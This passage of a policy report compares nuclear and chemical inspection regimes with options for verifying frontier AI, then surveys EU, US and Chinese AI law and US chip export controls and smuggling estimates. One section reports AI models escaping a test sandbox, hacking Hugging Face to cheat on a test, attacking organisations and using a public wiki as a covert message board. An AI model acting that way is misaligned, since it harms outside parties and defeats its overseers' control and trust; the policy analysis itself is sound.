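An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. In a 2015 deal, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the deal's limits. The sites had been detected late, but the response had produced limits that inspectors could check. The IAEA (2025) puts the cost of monitoring the deal and the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year. The United States left the deal in 2018 because the first Trump administration considered its terms too weak, and Iran then began to exceed the limits.

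In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

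On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A September agreement on new procedures let inspectors return to many undamaged sites. Iran cancelled it in November, after the Board demanded more information about the country's uranium. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026 and interrupted inspections again.

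Meanwhile, the Board kept postponing the report to the Security Council that its statute requires. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says each delay was meant to give Iran another chance to change course. The Board voted for the referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. The delay had lasted fifteen months, longer than the gap between the leading AI developers and their rivals. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says action is unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any sanctions. The Council's older sanctions had already been reimposed in 2025, but they did not restore inspectors' access.

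By late November 2026, IAEA inspectors had still not entered Iran's bombed nuclear sites. In the previous quarter, they had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). They did not know where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Highly enriched uranium that the IAEA aims to check monthly had gone unchecked for seventeen months.

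Iran maintains that the attacks have made safe access impossible, while the IAEA has said that no technical reason prevents it. Inspectors kept good track of Iran's declared uranium until the war, but the response failed. Diplomacy was slow and open to a veto, and the military attacks destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants but left nobody outside Iran able to verify where the uranium was.

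### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, but none had done so by the end of 2024.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 an international operation had removed them all from the country. But the declaration was incomplete, and inspectors missed part of the stock. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The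 evidence justified stronger measures, but Russia's support for Syria blocked them in the Security Council.

The US government concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and it imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in an election. Wasil, writing that November, found that the OPCW had opened no official investigation. Its rules let governments request one, so the failure was mainly in the response.

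### Where the comparison with AI holds

Inspectors found uranium in Syria months after the reactor there was destroyed, but an AI training run leaves no comparable physical trace. Its electricity use is visible only during the run, the chips look the same afterwards whatever they computed, and the finished model fits on a few disks. Inspectors would therefore need records made during the run. Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, though, because they are separate objects with serial numbers and can be counted without measurement error.

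The number of sites need not be a problem if the rules cover only frontier training, which needs a few very large data centres. The IAEA already covers far more sites than that. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents, as in Scher and colleagues' treaty, is far harder to police because 16 H100s fit in two ordinary servers.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal Uppsala University published in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari find three weaknesses in comparisons between AI and arms control. One is that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Sarin doesn't raise this problem because it has no civilian use. Uranium, like AI, has both civilian and military uses, but the IAEA can measure how enriched it is, while compute is a much rougher guide to danger.

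Another is pay. An IAEA or OPCW inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so AI companies would try to hire the best inspectors. The companies' trade secrets also have much more market value than the layout of a state-owned reactor, so the OPCW's work in private chemical plants is a better precedent on this point than the IAEA's.

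The third weakness is the pace of change. The chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

The hardest part of nuclear inspections to copy may be the political bargain behind them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. The others give them up in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. The five, which include the United States and China, admit inspectors voluntarily, and only to selected facilities, from which they can withdraw material, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. In 2024 the five had ten such facilities under safeguards in total, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. An agency for frontier AI would have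 to do most of its work in the United States and China, where the IAEA does very little.

Treaties between the superpowers are a closer precedent for that. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. It shows that rivals can accept each other's inspectors on sensitive sites for years. But inspectors watching a gate could miss a trained model, because it can be sent out over a network cable.

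### Which nuclear tools could work on AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time. Critics who reject an "IAEA for AI" usually compare whole organisations. For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent for AI models or compute, then assesses how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need several governments, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

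| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, which software updates twice a day and analysts check | Public database of model releases, company announcements, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond a country's legal duties | Extra disclosures by developers, such as misuse cases and compute use | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

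Independent researchers could build the database without permission from any government or company. The voluntary reports depend on developers' goodwill, although a threat of legislation might encourage them. The hardware list scores lowest because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. These ratings measure how easy each tool is to introduce, not how much it would reveal. Only the hardware list could show that chips are missing, and the other two tools are unlikely to expose a developer that wants to hide a run.

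More broadly, Krawec advises combining sources. The IAEA compares what a country declares with what inspectors measure and what others publish, so a false declaration has to match both. AI researchers could start comparing companies' disclosures with public information now, but inspections would still need an agreement.

### The Uppsala proposal

Andersson Sundén and colleagues started from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many countries use an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. An organisation's inspectors rely on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors do. The figures describe how governments wrote their treaties, not which kind of inspection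 caught more cheating.

The paper concludes that an AI treaty with many members needs a new organisation. Its institutions, including its dealings with industry, would be modelled on the OPCW. Its technical design would draw on the organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which runs a worldwide network of 337 facilities to detect nuclear explosions. Verification would rely mainly on a similar network for AI, using data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, plus information that companies volunteer. On-site inspections would be a second layer, used to investigate anomalies, respond to members' requests and make routine visits to the largest facilities.

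Challenge inspections go unused because governments rarely accuse a country that has a powerful protector. The third element is meant to solve this by having an unusual pattern in the compute data trigger an inspection automatically. The proposal also includes a promise by members not to obstruct each other's satellites and other national intelligence tools. All ten such promises in the database come from two-country treaties, so one in a treaty with many members would be new.

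The test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, even though the 1996 treaty has never entered into force and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. An AI network might likewise start work before every major power had agreed to inspections. But the test-ban network can detect shock waves from an explosion without the testing country's cooperation, while much of the data on electricity and cloud use would have to come from the governments and companies being monitored. And although the automatic trigger removes the need for an accuser, a government could still refuse to let the inspectors in, as Iran has done.

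## Can one country's law bind developers everywhere?

Rival governments cannot veto the penalties in a country's own law, but those penalties work only on companies with something to lose in its territory. The European Union is the best test of how far such a law reaches, because it has the most demanding law in force for frontier models and nearly every company subject to its strictest rules is American or Chinese.

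### Whom the AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that this covers any supply of a model for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A Beijing company that gives its model away to Europeans can therefore have the same duties as a Paris company that sells one.

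A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. The developer must notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Drafters of the EU's code of practice for these duties assumed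 they would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold for presumed systemic risk can try to show that the model is safe, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The power to designate matters most for efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1, which used less than half the threshold compute.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from the systemic-risk duties, but it makes them harder to apply to versions that others modify. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for it only after using more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safety restrictions takes a tiny fraction of that. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

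### What the Commission can do to a developer

National regulators enforce much of the Act, but the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The duties under those rules began in August 2025, and the powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) sorts these powers by article of the Act in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
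|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it |
| Measures (Article 93) | Order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer or for refusing access to a model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators looked at. Several of the treaty designs would give their inspectors less access.

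Cases normally move slowly. Before ordering measures, the Commission usually holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

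The largest possible fine depends on a company's turnover. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Four such quarters would make $40 billion, and 3% of that is $1.2 billion. The limit for a decision in 2027 would probably be somewhat lower, because the Act counts turnover in the previous financial year and OpenAI earned less early in 2026. The €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

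A fine of $1.2 billion equals eleven days of OpenAI's revenue. The company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in that quarter, so it was losing as much every ten days to stay ahead. A developer in that position might well regard a fine as one more cost of the race. Withdrawal from the EU market is a stronger threat, because for any company that makes more than 3% of its sales there, a year without those sales would cost more than the maximum fine.

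### The first four months

Reports differ on when the Commission first used these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August 2026. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he is well placed to know. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that the Commission acted "this week", which fits Mätzler's date. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives 1 September, which is probably wrong.

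Mills merges two groups of companies. More than 30 received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

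A small staff must judge the answers. The unit responsible has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff. If the rules cover 5 to 15 companies, 40 people would mean roughly three to eight for each. The staff have help from a European Commission panel of 60 independent experts and from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

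Even so, the Commission depends on developers to report honestly, much as the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq depended on the government's declarations before 1991. In November, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders asking the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Models that broke out of their tests

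OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission's powers took effect days after OpenAI's disclosure, so these incidents became the first serious test of those powers.

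The Commission began with warnings. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The Commission had already received an incident report from OpenAI about a separate episode, in which the company's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

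In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests about the summer's break-ins. It had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

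By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, ordered any changes or fined anyone. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

A case can take years to produce a penalty. The European Commission opened one against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023, and fined it €120 million in December 2025. If a case against OpenAI began in January 2027 and took as long, it would end in January 2029. By then, OpenAI would probably have replaced the models in question several times.

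The Commission could also lose. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts the incidents out of reach. However, the exclusion has limits that could help the Commission:

- It ends when a model goes on the market. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, and if it was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion would be hard to invoke for it.
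- It does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The models certainly reached the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a simulated environment, and nobody had planned one.
- The incidents may be evidence that a company assessed its risks badly, and the duty to assess them applies to models on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may take this route.

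If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap. A frontier model may be most dangerous before its release, when its abilities are least understood and its developer may have switched off its safeguards for testing.

### Models that nobody sells

A company could keep its best model off the market and use it only for its own work, such as designing the next model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act still applies, because it covers AI systems a company puts into service for its own use as well as those it sells. A general-purpose model comes under the Act once it is part of such a system. But models a company develops and uses solely for scientific research are exempt. The Act's preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights.

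The Act also refers to a developer's own use "in the Union", so a developer that ran a secret model only in California to speed up its own research would probably have no obligations under it. Belfield's plan has a similar gap.

The Act also excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. It still covers a model that a company sells to both armies and the public, because of the civilian sales. It does not cover a government's own secret project, and regulators in Brussels could not inspect one in Nevada or Xinjiang even if it did.

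### Do European rules spread?

Supporters of the Act often reply that it will shape behaviour far beyond Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that wants to sell in a large, strictly regulated market may find it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each market. Governments elsewhere may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them.

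The effect depends on whether a company can easily separate its European business from the rest. For AI, that depends on the rule. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule about training data or protecting the weights is likely to affect every customer. But a company can easily switch off a finished model in one region or release it there later. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after Britain and the United States. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models from European users.

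These delays protect Europeans less than they might seem to. OpenAI's test models harmed Hugging Face, which did not have to be a customer to be affected. A European order to withdraw a model would likewise cut off its European customers but leave it running in California. The Act can change a frontier developer's worldwide conduct only if the developer would rather change than lose those customers.

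Most large developers have decided to stay and cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It is hard to tell how much the code has changed what they do, because leading developers were already publishing safety policies, and the code was partly based on them. Compliance is patchy even on simple matters. Euractiv reports that many developers have published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

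Chinese developers have less to fear, since a company with no European staff, few European assets and a free product can decline to pay a fine. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its use of personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model.

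Other governments have copied parts of the Act in weaker form. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes extra safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The law's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

The US government has pushed back against EU digital regulation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. After the EU fined X, his government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the United States. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and later. Mills attributes the delays partly to complaints from European companies. The duties for frontier models went ahead on schedule, but the Commission has not yet imposed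 a penalty under them, so its willingness to enforce them is untested.

The United States also has more direct leverage. The EU can close its market to American models, but the United States can also cut off Europe's access to them. In June 2026 the United States restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Cornelißen cites this to warn European developers how quickly they can lose a model they build on. The Commission does not treat its own law as sufficient, and Virkkunen is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international.

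### American law

The leading developers have their offices, staff and most valuable assets in the United States, so it could enforce rules on them far more easily than the EU can. No federal law requires them to make frontier models safe, but two states have acted.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Unlike the EU's law, it plainly covers internal use, because developers must give the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in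 models that only their own staff use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After the legislature passed it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

The penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which OpenAI earns in about 13 minutes at an annual revenue of $40 billion. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets a regulator stop a training run or order a safer design. The laws may still work fairly well as disclosure rules, since a developer that makes a false public statement about safety could also face lawsuits and lose customers. But a developer that published a reckless plan and followed it might break neither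 law.

Federal law could also override both laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Trump administration wants this, arguing that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot repeal a state law, so pre-emption needs either a court victory or an act of Congress. According to Mills, a House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years while leaving states free to regulate its use. California's and New York's laws are mostly about development, so the act would probably suspend them.

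A strong federal law could pre-empt state laws without weakening the rules. It would bind developers in every state and give foreign governments a single American standard to match. The danger is that a federal law would remove the state duties and put little in their place.

Two bills from September 2026 would go much further than the state laws. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce that could set enforceable standards. The penalty for breaking them could reach $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for one violation that lasted a year. That is large compared with the penalties in the state laws but only 0.2% of OpenAI's current annualized revenue. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on their bill by October.

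Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the listed traits are broad enough to cover existing systems. The bill would bind nearly all the current leading developers but not their Chinese rivals, so by itself it might gain only about six months, which is what Scher and colleagues estimate for an American pause. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both would need the president's signature.

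### Chinese law

China regulated generative AI before the EU or the United States did. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before launching a service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can order companies to suspend services that break the rules. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

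Under these rules, a chatbot cannot legally launch without approval, but the rules mainly control what it says. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks, most of them about content, including subversion, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. In one test, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. The test measures censorship and over-caution, but a model could pass it and still be able to break into a company's network.

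The Interim Measures exempt research and any service that is not open to the mainland public. They also set no compute threshold, so a company can train a model of any size and use it internally or offer it only abroad without going through this process. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for closer monitoring of AI risks, but do not specifically require frontier developers to assess dangerous capabilities.

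China's written rules probably understate the government's power. Officials can stop a company's project without a detailed statute, and founders know this. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell from Chinese law what a developer may do. China's rules also have little influence over American developers, which have almost no frontier model sales in China to lose.

### Matching laws instead of a treaty

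Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so the two countries could bind nearly all of them by each passing the same law. Neither government would need power over the other's companies. They could do this without a treaty, which would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and without first building an agency. The EU's law would cover France's Mistral and any other developer that sells in Europe. Each country could begin with a rule it wanted anyway, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft.

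The existing laws are a long way from matching.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million, or loss of the EU market |
| California | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly from developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
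| New York, from 2027 | Largely as in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| China's Interim Measures | Services open to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment, register, control content | Suspension of the service |

California and New York show that two legislatures can align their laws without a treaty when both want to. But they share a language and a legal system, they regulate the same few companies, and neither fears that the other will use AI against it. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, then keep changing their thresholds together as training became more efficient.

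Banking is a less encouraging precedent. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agrees on how much capital banks should hold. Its standards have no legal force, so each member writes them into its own law, and reviewers from other countries publicly grade how faithfully it has done so. This has produced broadly similar rules across the world's main financial centres. Yet American regulators missed the 2023 start date for the latest standards, and the EU then twice postponed its version of the rules on trading risk so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage. AI developers would have at least as strong an argument for delay if the country that had yet to act were a military rival.

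A penalty can help discourage countries from weakening such laws. Under the global minimum tax that more than 130 countries backed in 2021, a large company that pays less than 15% in one country can owe the difference in another, so a government gains little by undercutting the rate. For AI, each country could bar models from developers whose home law was too weak, much as the certification plan of Trager and colleagues would. That might work on a company with many European customers, but it would do little between the United States and China, because their frontier developers sell so little in each other's markets. American pressure also weakened the tax arrangement itself when governments agreed in January 2026 to exempt companies with American parents from its main cross-border charges.

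The United States and China could instead each write a law that lapses if the other country repeals its own. That would reassure a government that fears being the only one to restrict its developers. But a single election or court ruling in the United States could then end the restrictions in both countries.

Repeal is public, but a government that kept its law and secretly told one favoured laboratory to ignore it would be much harder to catch. The military exemptions would also give it a legal way to do this. In the racing game described earlier, a deal holds only if the chance of discovering such cheating in time is high enough, and reading the other country's laws barely raises that chance. Each government would need evidence of what the other's data centres were doing, which would require much of the inspection system that matching laws were supposed to avoid.

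## How well do export controls and chip tracking work?

A government can try to keep the best hardware out of a rival's data centres even if it cannot see inside them. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022 through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods or services go to foreign buyers. The controls do not need China's agreement, and most of the sellers they bind have assets within reach of American courts. They are harder to enforce after the sale, because of diversion, the movement of chips to places or users that their licences do not allow.

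### Few companies can make an AI chip

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips but manufactures none of them. TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, along with the chips that AMD and Google design. TSMC prints the finest circuits by projecting patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can do this. A factory without them can repeat exposures on older machines, but that takes longer and spoils more chips.

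An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Nearly all of it comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

China makes AI chips too, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the supply as prone to defects and spread thinly among developers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable models that were built entirely in China by 2025 and whose training hardware was public.

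Most of the companies in this chain are outside the United States. Under its foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over foreign-made chips if certain American technology or software was used to make them, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some.

American allies have limited patience with export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would push them to stop selling China several more kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some of ASML's older machines. If they refused, the US would apply its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch government has called that unacceptable, according to a South Korean newspaper report, Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which should protect those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

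### What a licence covers

A seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, and states what it is selling, how many, to whom and for what use. Officials from several departments can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. For the most powerful AI chips going to China, they apply a presumption of denial.

In January 2026 BIS relaxed this for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips, which officials now consider case by case. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets a ceiling of 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 or an H100 reaches about 16,000 TPP with 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the ceiling.

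To use this route, the seller must certify several things:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what American customers receive.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample before export, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
- The buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely. The application must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

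All these checks either happen before shipment or rely on a promise about what will happen afterwards. After delivery, a licence does not let officials monitor where the chips are, who logs in to them or what they compute.

BIS can inspect in person, but it has little money to do so. When CNAS wrote, BIS had a budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million a year went to enforcing export controls. The smugglers in three cases that journalists had uncovered probably made about $140 million in profit.

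Licences also help only where the rules require them. Until November 2026, American rules generally let sellers send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, unless a Chinese company owned the buyer. The largest known cases of diversion involve companies in Southeast Asia.

### How many chips leak

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from indictments, news reports and online adverts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received 660,000 H100-equivalents illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It compares its results with those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

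| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS's better-known figure of about 140,000 chips for 2024 includes all kinds, many of them weaker than an H100. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

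Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on sales within China. First, it added up public allegations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for claims that may be false, and scaled up for undiscovered cases. This gave a middle estimate of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China, somewhere between 20 and 200 in 2025, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000.

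The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's middle guess is a quarter, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If only 10% is detected, smuggling may have brought China more computing power than legal imports and domestic production combined.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at roughly the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case described below. Customs data are messy, and some of these servers may be the same ones that appear in the indictments, but a gap this large from one country makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

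The controls have still had an effect. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, which implies that China has only about 9% of the world total even with those chips. That figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's low share also partly reflects Beijing's own decisions, because China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed exports again in July 2025.

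### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

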